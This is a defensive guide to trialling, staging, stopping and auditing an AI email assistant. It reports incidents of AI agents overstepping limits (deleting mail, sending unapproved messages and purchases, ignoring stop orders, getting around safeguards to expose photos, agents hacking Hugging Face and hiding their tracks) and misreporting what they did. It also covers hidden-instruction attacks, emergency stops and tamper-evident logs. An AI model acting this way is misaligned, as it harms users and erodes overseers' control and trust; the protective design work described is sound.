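| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 750 days | 2,000 days | 1 |

The trial in the last row would take three working years even at the faster pace. No trial a consultant could run will show that an assistant is safe enough to take an action that would be disastrous even once.

A single error also lengthens the trial considerably. With one error in *n* actions, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. After one error in 300 actions, the consultant can conclude only that the rate is below 1.6%, and needs about 475 actions in total, with no second error, to get back below 1%.

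The 15 daily replies and acceptances need a separate count, because good filing is little evidence that the assistant writes well. In seven and a half days, it proposes about 188 labelling and archiving actions but only 112 replies and acceptances. If all 112 are right, the upper limit on the error rate for replies and acceptances is 2.7%.

Unnoticed errors make the assistant's record look cleaner than it is. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they judged every action. If the consultant catches errors at the same rate, 300 apparently clean actions support an upper limit of 1.7% on the error rate.

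A bigger problem is that errors cluster, so a long job is closer to one trial than to hundreds. If each run counts as one trial, then after 20 clean morning runs, which take four working weeks, the chance that a run goes wrong could still be as high as 14%.

Above all, the formula assumes that later actions take place under the same conditions as the tested ones, and Yue's case breaks that assumption. Fortune (2026) describes how she went from a small "toy" list to an inbox too large for the instructions she had used in the pilot. The assistant's error rate was apparently close to zero until the text no longer fitted, and then almost every action was wrong. As far as her posts show, no compaction happened during the successful weeks. So *n* was zero for actions after a compaction, and the clean record on the toy inbox set no limit on their error rate.

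### Test for size, length of run and unusual mail

The consultant therefore needs trials under the conditions that will differ in the real mailbox. For size, a script can fill the test account with 2,000 invented messages and then 20,000, including long threads with quoted text. At each size, the assistant gets Yue's task, which is to suggest what to archive or delete and wait. The developer counts two things:

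- **Attempts:** how often the model tries to act before it has approval. A jump after a compaction means that the rule has dropped out of the text or lost its force.
- **Actions:** how many of those attempts change the mailbox. The number should be zero at every size, because the gate holds each call.

If the software allows it, the developer can also set compaction to start after 20 messages instead of 1,000, so that 30 test runs take an afternoon. Thirty clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 10% per run, so they can't replace the gate.

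Someone using a finished product may not be able to see when compaction happens. To check for it, they can begin a long session with a harmless instruction, such as "end every answer with the number of messages you've read". If the number stops appearing, the assistant has probably lost other instructions too. It may have lost some even if the number keeps appearing, because a summary can keep one instruction and drop another.

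Some faults take time to appear, so the consultant should test long runs separately. One Meta employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors, according to internal posts seen by Paul of Reuters. A five-minute demonstration would not have revealed the problem. The trial should last as long as the longest job the consultant plans to delegate and include one overnight run, with a marked message arriving near the end. The consultant should also compare a session that has been open for two weeks with a fresh one. If the old session does worse, starting a new one each morning is an easy fix.

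Unusual mail is harder to test because a short trial may not include any. If one message in 1,000 would confuse the assistant, the consultant gets one about every eight working days. An eight-day trial has a 38% chance of including none. Mail that arrives only at the end of a quarter will almost certainly be missing from the trial.

The consultant can look through the past year for awkward cases and write invented versions of them for the test account. Good candidates include:

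- a thread in which two clients with the same first name discuss different projects
- a client's request to delete an earlier attachment, which may be perfectly genuine
- an automatic reply to the assistant's own message, which could start an endless exchange
- an invitation with no end time, or one in another language
- a contract that looks like a newsletter because a signing service sent it

Email volume will still jump later, so the connector can count unread messages and switch to suggest-only mode whenever there are more than in the largest successful test. On the first morning after a holiday, with 1,200 unread messages, the assistant would propose actions for all of them but carry out none.

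### Seven stages and their limits

The table below applies this to the consultant. A "serious error" is one that reaches another person, loses a message or passes on private information. Putting a newsletter in the wrong folder doesn't count, although a pattern of such mistakes is a reason to wait. The figures of 300 come from the arithmetic above. The other numbers are judgements, and someone with a busier mailbox or more sensitive clients should change them.

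| Stage | Power added | Evidence needed to advance | Daily limit | What sends the assistant back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Artificial account | All planned tools, but only with invented mail and test addresses | The checks before activation, plus 30 clean runs, some at the real mailbox's size | None | Any failed check, which the developer fixes and repeats |
| 2. Read-only access | Reading real mail and seeing busy times | Ten working days of summaries that miss nothing urgent | One summary and ten questions | It misses an urgent message or reads from the wrong account |
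| 3. Suggest-only mode | Proposing specific actions in the chat window | 300 replies and acceptances and 300 other proposals, with no serious error | 40 proposals | A proposal follows a stranger's hidden instruction or reveals one client's mail to another |
| 4. Drafts | Saving replies in the drafts folder | 100 drafts with the right facts and recipients | 10 drafts | The Sent folder contains something the consultant didn't send |
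| 5. Reversible changes | Labelling and archiving | 300 correct changes, and one whole batch successfully undone | 25 changes, in batches of five | It changes a message outside the batch, or the consultant can't undo a change |
| 6. Sending with approval | Sending messages and answering invitations after the consultant approves each one | 300 approved actions with no serious error, including 100 of the kind that will run unattended | 15 actions | Anything goes out without approval or differs from what the consultant approved |
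| 7. Unattended action | Sending one narrow kind of message without asking | None, as this is the last stage, but the consultant checks every message weekly | 5 messages | The first wrong message |

Stages 2 and 3 can use the same permissions, but in stage 3 the assistant proposes specific actions, which the consultant can mark right or wrong. It's best for the consultant to deal with a batch of mail before looking at the proposals, since a plausible suggestion can influence the decision it will be compared with. Disagreements aren't always the assistant's mistakes, because sometimes it will have noticed a deadline that the consultant missed.

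The consultant activates the assistant at stage 4. On Microsoft 365, they can withhold the `Mail.Send` permission until stage 6. On Gmail, where the scopes for drafts and labels also allow sending, they can rely on a connector that has no sending tool or skip stages 4 and 5.

Daily limits reduce the damage from clustered errors, which the 3/*n* rule handles badly. The Daily Star mentions a software engineer, Chris Boyd, who gave OpenClaw access to iMessage and found it sending more than 500 unsolicited messages. A daily limit of 15 would have stopped it after 15 messages. The connector or a proxy has to count the messages, because a limit written into the prompt can disappear, as Yue's instruction did.

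Batches work in a similar way. The assistant lists five messages, archives them and stops until the consultant has checked the result. After 100 correct changes, the consultant could allow batches of ten. With batches of five, an accident like Yue's would have moved five messages before the assistant stopped for her to check.

Stage 7 suits very few kinds of message. One candidate is a reminder of a meeting's time, sent to guests of an event the consultant created. Ordinary code fills in the date and recipients from the calendar, and the assistant decides only whether a reminder is needed. The 100 clean examples from stage 6 suggest an error rate below 3%. At five messages a day, up to about 38 a year could be wrong, which is tolerable only because the worst mistake is an unnecessary reminder. Messages that commit the consultant to a fee should stay at stage 6 indefinitely.

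Going back a stage means withdrawing the tool or scope the same day, without waiting to find the cause and even if the assistant apologizes convincingly. Once the developer has fixed the fault, the count starts again from zero. If a message goes out without approval, the gate has failed, and the consultant should return all the way to suggest-only mode and repeat the tests of the gate.

Completing stages 2 to 6 one after another takes about 72 working days, or more than three months. Running stages 4 and 5 together saves two weeks, and the consultant gets useful summaries from the start. But the model may change during that time. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT in May 2026, updated it twice by the end of June and began moving chats to GPT-6 in October. A record built with one model is weaker evidence of how the next one will behave. The consultant can keep the awkward test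 cases, run them again whenever the model changes, and drop back one stage for a week before continuing.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta staged their releases

OpenAI added powers to ChatGPT in roughly this order. The dates come from its general release notes and from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a separate set for company workspaces:

| Date | New power | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| August 12–13, 2025 | Using Gmail and Google Calendar as sources in ordinary chats | Pro users, then Plus users |
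| March 13, 2026 | Drafting email and setting up meetings through Google and Microsoft apps | Business workspaces whose administrators switched it on |
| April 8, 2026 | Sending from shared Outlook mailboxes and changing shared calendars | Users with the necessary Microsoft permissions |
| June 8, 2026 | Sending email from a chat, after the user chooses to send the draft | Paying users on the web |
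| September 29, 2026 | Dots, which keep working between conversations | Some Pro and Business Premium users |

OpenAI took seven months to go from read actions to write actions, and another three to release the general sending feature. Some controls came later than the features they governed. Administrators got a simple option to allow only read actions on April 20, more than five weeks after write actions appeared. On June 18, ten days after the sending feature, OpenAI announced a setting for when ChatGPT must ask before using apps. Both delays were less serious than they sound, because write actions were off by default and users had to choose to send each draft.

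OpenAI also updated the permissions for its Microsoft apps on March 11, two days before it announced the write actions. An administrator who approved the new permissions straight away granted access that ChatGPT didn't yet use.

Anthropic let Claude create Gmail drafts before letting it send them. Claude gained the ability to send in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026). Anthropic's release notes don't list this change, so the date comes from press reports. Powerdrill, a software vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic's page for the connector as saying that Claude asks for approval by default, although 9to5Google titled its article *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. For Microsoft 365, Anthropic announced drafting and sending together on July 7, so there was no separate drafting stage.

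Meta restricted where Muse was available more than what it could do. When it launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, it could already send email and sell a car for its user. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar we needed to".

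In launch week, employees were still reporting serious flaws. Paul describes a tester who asked about toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its safeguards and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another employee had found Muse so useful for travel plans that it became "the third participant" on a honeymoon. The posts show that Meta launched Muse with known problems, but individual reports can't establish how often it fails. Meta didn't respond to Reuters' questions about the problems.

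A company can learn things from a gradual release that no single user can, because a fault that affects one mailbox in 10,000 will appear quickly among millions of users. But the release notes and Meta's announcement don't give an error rate that a product had to reach before it gained a new power. The release of a feature is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a particular mailbox. The consultant can leave new powers switched off and go through the stages anyway.

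### Do stages create false confidence?

Yue's accident can also be read as an argument against stages. She wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had been working on her toy inbox for weeks. Without those weeks, she might have watched the first run on her real inbox more closely. A formal system of stages could make overconfidence worse, because passing a stage feels like official approval. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that attention can fade with routine, and the consultant would reach the riskiest stages after months of mostly good results.

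The objection is right about how people react to a good record, but Yue's setup lacked most of the stages in the table. She went straight from a small inbox to a large one, where OpenClaw was able to delete mail and had only a one-sentence instruction in the chat not to, so it wasn't in suggest-only mode as defined here. With a read-only connection, losing that instruction would have produced a list of bad suggestions, however confident she had become.

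Stages are most useful when they don't depend on the user staying alert. The consultant should write down the criteria for advancing before the trial starts, because after two good weeks it is tempting to treat 180 clean actions as close enough to the required 300. The limits outside the model should stay in place at every stage, including the last. Users don't have to go through all seven stages, because an assistant that summarises mail and suggests replies may already save most of the time the consultant hoped to save.

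The consultant's attention also needs testing. During stages 3 and 6, a developer can plant ten wrong proposals over two weeks, such as a reply to the wrong Anna or an acceptance that clashes with another meeting. The software marks them so that they can't run even if the consultant approves them. Catching all ten suggests that the consultant notices at least 74% of such errors. If the consultant misses two or three, some of the 300 "clean" actions probably contained errors too, and the assistant should stay at its current stage.

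## Stop the assistant, undo its actions and find out what it did

A staged rollout and daily limits keep most accidents small, but they don't prevent all of them. The consultant may discover that a client has replied to an email the consultant never approved. The consultant then has to cut off the assistant's access, repair what they can and find out what else it did. They can't rely on the assistant for any of this, so each of these tasks needs a tool that works without it.

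### Why typing "stop" is a weak control

A "stop" typed in the chat is more text for the model, which reads new text only between steps. If the current step moves a single email, the delay is a second or two. But if the model has written one command that works through every email older than a certain date, that whole command is one step, and the "stop" may arrive after the command has gone through all of them. Some software holds new chat messages until the entire run ends.

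When the order to stop arrives, the model that made the mistake has to interpret it. It might take "stop" to mean the current email, the current task or everything. The order also may not reach every part of the assistant, because a second agent working on the calendar has its own conversation and a task scheduled for 3 a.m. may start a new one.

Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) retells how OpenClaw ignored the orders Summer Yue sent from her phone. It also cites a Kiteworks report in which 60% of organisations did not know how to stop a misbehaving agent quickly. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from such worries. The consultant can take a minute to check that they can find the page for withdrawing the assistant's access.

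### Four ways to stop it without the model's help

The table lists the stronger controls, with the strongest last. The speeds are typical, and the consultant should measure them during the tests before activation.

| Control | How fast it acts | From a phone? | Calls already under way | Scheduled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the run in the assistant's app | Usually within seconds | Usually | A call that has reached the provider will finish | Stay scheduled |
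| End the process on the computer | At once | Only with remote access to that computer | As above | May start again if the software restarts itself |
| Disconnect the connector in the assistant's settings | Seconds to minutes | Usually | As above | Run, but can't reach the account through this connector |
| Revoke access at the provider | Google: usually within minutes. Microsoft: sometimes over an hour | Yes, in any browser | As above | Fail when they call the provider |

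Cancelling a run relies on the maker's software to stop the assistant, whether or not the model would follow an instruction to stop. Only people who run the assistant themselves, as OpenClaw users do, can end its process. Closing a phone app does not necessarily stop the assistant. Meta advertises that Muse keeps working on longer tasks after people close the app.

Disconnecting the connector still relies on its maker to stop using the access token. Revoking access at Google or Microsoft doesn't, so it is the strongest control for most people, though not always the fastest. At Microsoft, revocation stops the connector from getting new access tokens, but one it already holds can remain valid until it expires, typically 60 to 90 minutes after Microsoft issued it. An assistant deleting one message a second could delete 5,400 in 90 minutes. On Microsoft 365, the consultant should therefore cancel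 the run, disconnect the connector and then revoke access.

None of the four controls affects work the assistant has already handed to the provider. If the assistant used a browser to schedule an email for tomorrow morning in Gmail, Google will send it even if the assistant has been disconnected, so the consultant has to cancel the email in Gmail.

It also helps to see where the damage comes from:

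```
wrong actions = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)
```

If the assistant bins 20 messages a minute, and the consultant takes 30 minutes to notice and another minute to stop it, it will bin 620 messages. Halving the time it takes to stop the assistant would save 10 of them, but noticing after five minutes would save 500. A developer can have the connector alert the consultant's phone whenever the assistant makes more than, say, ten changes in a minute. The alert should be a text message or push notification, because the assistant could archive an email.

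### Microsoft's two answers to the problem

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for the models it builds. WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the document is meant to ensure that future AI never resists being shut down. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model must fail a task if completing it would break a rule in the code.

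The draft does not describe how any current assistant behaves. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks, promised a revised version before the end of the year and plans to use it to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would train its models on the code after the consultation, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

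Such training would make the model more likely to halt at once when the user types "stop", instead of finishing the job first. But the model can't act on a message that the software hasn't delivered, and it may misinterpret which task the user wants to end.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed safeguards against compromised AI models in a post on October 10. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) counts seven rules in the post. According to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, he wants companies to assume that a model is compromised, contain it from the start and have an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person pause or shut it down in the middle of a task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the brake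 would not depend on the model detecting its own mistake.

Nadella argues, without assuming that models are malicious, that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. This applies equally to an assistant with access to one person's mailbox. Microsoft sells AI infrastructure to companies and may profit if they take his advice, but his reasoning still holds, and Microsoft's own products should be held to it. If revoking an assistant's access to Outlook can take over an hour, it is too slow to use as an emergency stop.

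Stopping the assistant in the middle of a task can leave work half done. If the consultant halts the Thursday request after the assistant has moved the meeting but before it has sent the email, the four guests may have a new invitation while the other seven people in the thread still expect the old time. Stopping is usually still better than letting a faulty run continue, but the consultant then has to find out exactly where the assistant stopped.

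### What the consultant can undo

These are the usual limits in Google's and Microsoft's services. A company's retention policy can change several of them, so the consultant should look up the settings for each account before activation.

| Action | Gmail and Google Calendar | Outlook mail and calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a message | Reversible at any time, from All Mail | Reversible at any time, from the Archive folder |
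| Bin a message | Reversible for 30 days | Personal accounts: 30 days. Work accounts: until the user or a company policy clears the folder |
| Permanently delete a message | The user normally can't reverse it. A Workspace administrator has 25 days | Work accounts: 14 days by default, or up to 30 if the administrator extends it. Personal accounts: 30 days |
| Send a message | "Undo send" works for 5 to 30 seconds, but only for mail sent from Gmail's own screens | A short undo delay in some versions. Recall works only within the same organisation |
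| Invite guests | The organiser can cancel, but guests keep the original email | The same |
| Move an event | The organiser can move it back, which may send another notice | The same |
| Delete an event | Reversible for about 30 days from the calendar's bin | Reversible while it remains in Deleted Items |

Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for a few seconds before sending it, but a message that a connector sends through Google's programming interface leaves immediately. The connector can add a delay by keeping each approved message in its own queue for ten minutes. If the consultant revokes access during that time, the connector can no longer send the queued messages. Each reply would go out ten minutes later, which few clients would notice.

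Outlook's 14-day recovery period doesn't cover messages that software removes with Microsoft's separate "permanent delete" operation. The user can't see or recover these messages in Outlook, though an administrator may still be able to retrieve them for a while. A connector for Microsoft 365 should leave that operation out.

Restoring a deleted event returns it to the consultant's calendar, but the guests may already have received a cancellation. The consultant should check the guest list and send a new invitation if necessary.

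Even reversible actions are hard to undo in large numbers. If the assistant has binned 620 messages, they're mixed with the ones the consultant binned on purpose, so restoring everything would bring back months of rubbish. A short script can restore only the messages the assistant moved, if there is a list of them. The consultant shouldn't ask the assistant to restore them, because that would mean giving back its access before anyone knows what went wrong.

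Some mistakes happen outside the mailbox, where none of these limits apply. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave one of his Grok Bot agents read-only access to his bank accounts. The permission worked as intended, since the agent moved no money, but the agent posted his balances to his company's Slack, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*. Mac could delete the post, but his employees had already seen it.

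### Disconnecting does not delete what the assistant has read

In August 2026, Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected her Google account from Instinct, an assistant that people use through messaging apps. Three hours later, Instinct sent her a summary of her email. According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct*, the connector was off, but Instinct had kept copies of earlier messages so it could search them. The last stored email apparently dated from before the disconnection, so the summary isn't evidence that Instinct still had access to Gmail.

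Vo's stop control had worked, but she couldn't have known that from the summary. A user who gets a summary after disconnecting the assistant should check whether it includes any message that arrived after the disconnection. If it does, the assistant still has access. The consultant can make this check easy by sending themselves a marked message straight after revoking access.

Instinct's maker has since published more detail in a privacy policy updated on November 17, which Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* describes. The company says that when a user disconnects Google Workspace, it stops using and keeping the data it got directly from there, unless the law requires otherwise. When a user disconnects another service, new data stops arriving but older data may remain, including anything in the chat history. The user can separately ask the company to delete that older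 data.

Other assistants pose the same problem. In Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a reporter who tried Muse, dots and Instinct advises people to wipe an agent's memory as well as disconnect their accounts. The consultant should first save the records they need, because clearing the memory and chats may remove evidence of what the assistant did.

### What a useful log records

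A log entry for one email from the Thursday request might look like this:

```
time       12 January 2027, 09:42:07
request    "move Thursday's meeting and tell everyone"
read       event 81f3, thread 5c20 (14 messages)
call       send_message(to = 4 full addresses, text = "...", attachments = none)
decision   approved by the consultant, on the phone, at 09:41:50
response   accepted by Gmail, message number 18c7
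```

The logged request lets the consultant judge whether the action was part of the task. The list of what the assistant read shows what it could have leaked, and may help the consultant find a message with a hidden instruction. The list should identify messages by number instead of copying their text, so that the log doesn't become a second copy of clients' mail.

Like an approval request, the log has to show the exact tool call, not the model's description of it. For each decision, it must also distinguish a click by the consultant from a standing rule or an automated review, because "approved" alone could mean that a model approved the call.

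The provider's response shows whether an action the assistant attempted took place. A call can succeed even if the response gets lost, so the log should mark any call without a response as "unknown" until somebody checks the Sent folder. The log should also include denied and failed calls, because 30 refused attempts to delete mail are an early warning.

Nadella asks for much the same when he writes that every meaningful action must leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence" (quoted in Financial Express, *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*). The log must therefore be somewhere the assistant can't write, which rules out the consultant's own mailbox and any folder the assistant can tidy. The connector or proxy should create the entries and store them under a separate login.

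The Indian Express reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July at times tried to cover their tracks. A mail assistant could also damage its log without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting old files to free up space. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents with their own email accounts and storage, was motivated partly by how little is known about agents that can modify their own state and infrastructure.

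A developer can make later changes visible by chaining the entries together:

```
fingerprint(n) = hash( fingerprint(n − 1) + entry(n) )
```

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and any change to the text gives a different code. Each log entry's hash depends on the one before, so altering Monday's entry changes every hash from Monday onward. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. To make this detectable, the software sends the latest hash each evening to the consultant's phone, where the assistant can't change it.

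People who use a finished product get whatever log the maker provides. Meta promises a record of everything Muse has done but doesn't specify in its announcement whether Muse or separate software writes it. The consultant can check the log by comparing a few entries a week with the Sent folder and the calendar. The Sent folder isn't fully independent, because an assistant with `gmail.modify` can trash the copy of a message it has sent. The recipient's inbox and the delivery logs that a company's administrator can search are better evidence.

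### Why the assistant's own account is not evidence

When the consultant asks "why did you send that?", the model generates an answer from the text available to it, and it has no record of its own workings. If the relevant tool result is no longer in the conversation, the model can make up something plausible, and it may agree with whatever the question suggests.

A log of the assistant's calls would have helped in two cases involving Instinct in September 2026. In one, the assistant read a login code from a user's Gmail and then misdescribed what it had done. The log would have included the number of the message containing the code. In the other, the assistant invented a document, and the log would have contained no call that opened or created it.

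Users also need a log to settle disputes about approval. Annica Benning, who uses Instinct for shopping, told Mint that it bought a bikini she hadn't approved. Instinct had sent her a link to approve its choice, and she thinks it could bypass the link because the purchase used store credit instead of a card. She learned of the purchase from the shop's confirmation email. That email is good evidence that the purchase happened, but it can't show whether anyone approved it. In August, Instinct sent a harmless email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor, without checking with her. She disconnected her email, and the AI Incident Database records that Instinct's maker later changed the software to prevent some actions.

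An assistant's account of what it did is no more reliable when it admits a mistake than when it denies one. After the Slack post, Mac's agent told him "That's on me" and blamed itself for choosing the wrong audience. Mac later wrote that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names. Someone can fix that fault, but the agent's apology didn't indicate what to change.

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* reports a Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account. A screenshot appears to show a reply in which ChatGPT wrote that it had searched the mailbox for FBI contacts, written the email and received a "SENT" confirmation from Gmail. The newspaper could not verify the story, and the original post has disappeared.

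Some people dismissed it because they thought ChatGPT could only chat. That is out of date, since ChatGPT can now send email through Gmail. The word "SENT" is also realistic, because Gmail attaches a label with that name to sent messages. But a model could write the same word without having sent anything, and a person could edit a screenshot. Other records would settle the matter:

| Record | ChatGPT sent it without permission | The user had approved it, perhaps through a setting | No email went out |
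|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the Sent folder or bin, with full technical headers | Present, unless someone deleted it | Present, unless someone deleted it | Absent |
| OpenAI's log of tool calls | A successful send with no valid approval | A successful send, with a click or a rule that allowed it | No successful send |
| Permission settings at that time | Approval required | Approval given or not required | Any |
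| The FBI's mail server | A matching message, if delivery succeeded | A matching message, if delivery succeeded | No matching message |

The screenshot of ChatGPT's confession fits all three columns. OpenAI's log and the permission settings matter most, because the email would show that it was sent, but not what sent it. Without the log and settings, there isn't enough evidence to conclude either that the assistant overrode its approval gate or that the story is a hoax.

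### A timed emergency drill

The consultant and the developer can practise in the test account. At a moment the consultant doesn't know in advance, a script starts working through the connector. It moves one meeting, sends one email to the guest address and then bins an invented message every two seconds. The consultant has only a phone and a printed sheet:

| Time since the alert | What the consultant does |
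|---|---|
| 0:00 | Starts a timer and doesn't type anything to the assistant |
| 0:15 | Cancels the run in the app |
| 1:00 | Revokes the connector's access at Google, using the saved shortcut |
| 2:00 | Disconnects the account in the assistant's settings and pauses scheduled tasks |
| 3:00 | Counts the messages in the bin and looks for new sent or scheduled mail |
| 5:00 | Counts again. If the number has risen, something still has access |
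| 10:00 | Saves the log and takes screenshots before changing anything |
| 15:00 | Checks forwarding addresses, filters, mailbox delegates and calendar sharing |
| 25:00 | Contacts everyone who received a wrong message or notice, starting with the most sensitive |
| 45:00 | Restores the binned messages from the log and puts the meeting back |
| 60:00 | Writes down what happened and what is still unknown |

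In the drill, the script cancels its own run when the consultant presses the button, so the consultant practises the same steps as in a real emergency. The consultant should repeat the drill once without the button to confirm that revoking access is enough to stop the script.

The check at 15 minutes is for changes that keep working after the assistant loses access. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that a hidden instruction could make an agent post private information from emails on a public website. In a real incident, the consultant should therefore also review what the assistant read. If it opened a login code or a reset link, they should change that account's password and sign out all its devices.

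A message to the wrong client may also start a legal deadline. Where the GDPR applies, a consultant who is responsible for leaked personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The consultant can use the log to tell the client what leaked and to whom.

Afterwards, the developer compares the consultant's findings with the script's list. On the first attempt, the consultant might revoke access after 50 seconds and restore every message, but miss the moved meeting because they checked only the mail. Adding the calendar to the check at three minutes fixes that. If the alert never reached the phone, the assistant should stay read-only until one does.
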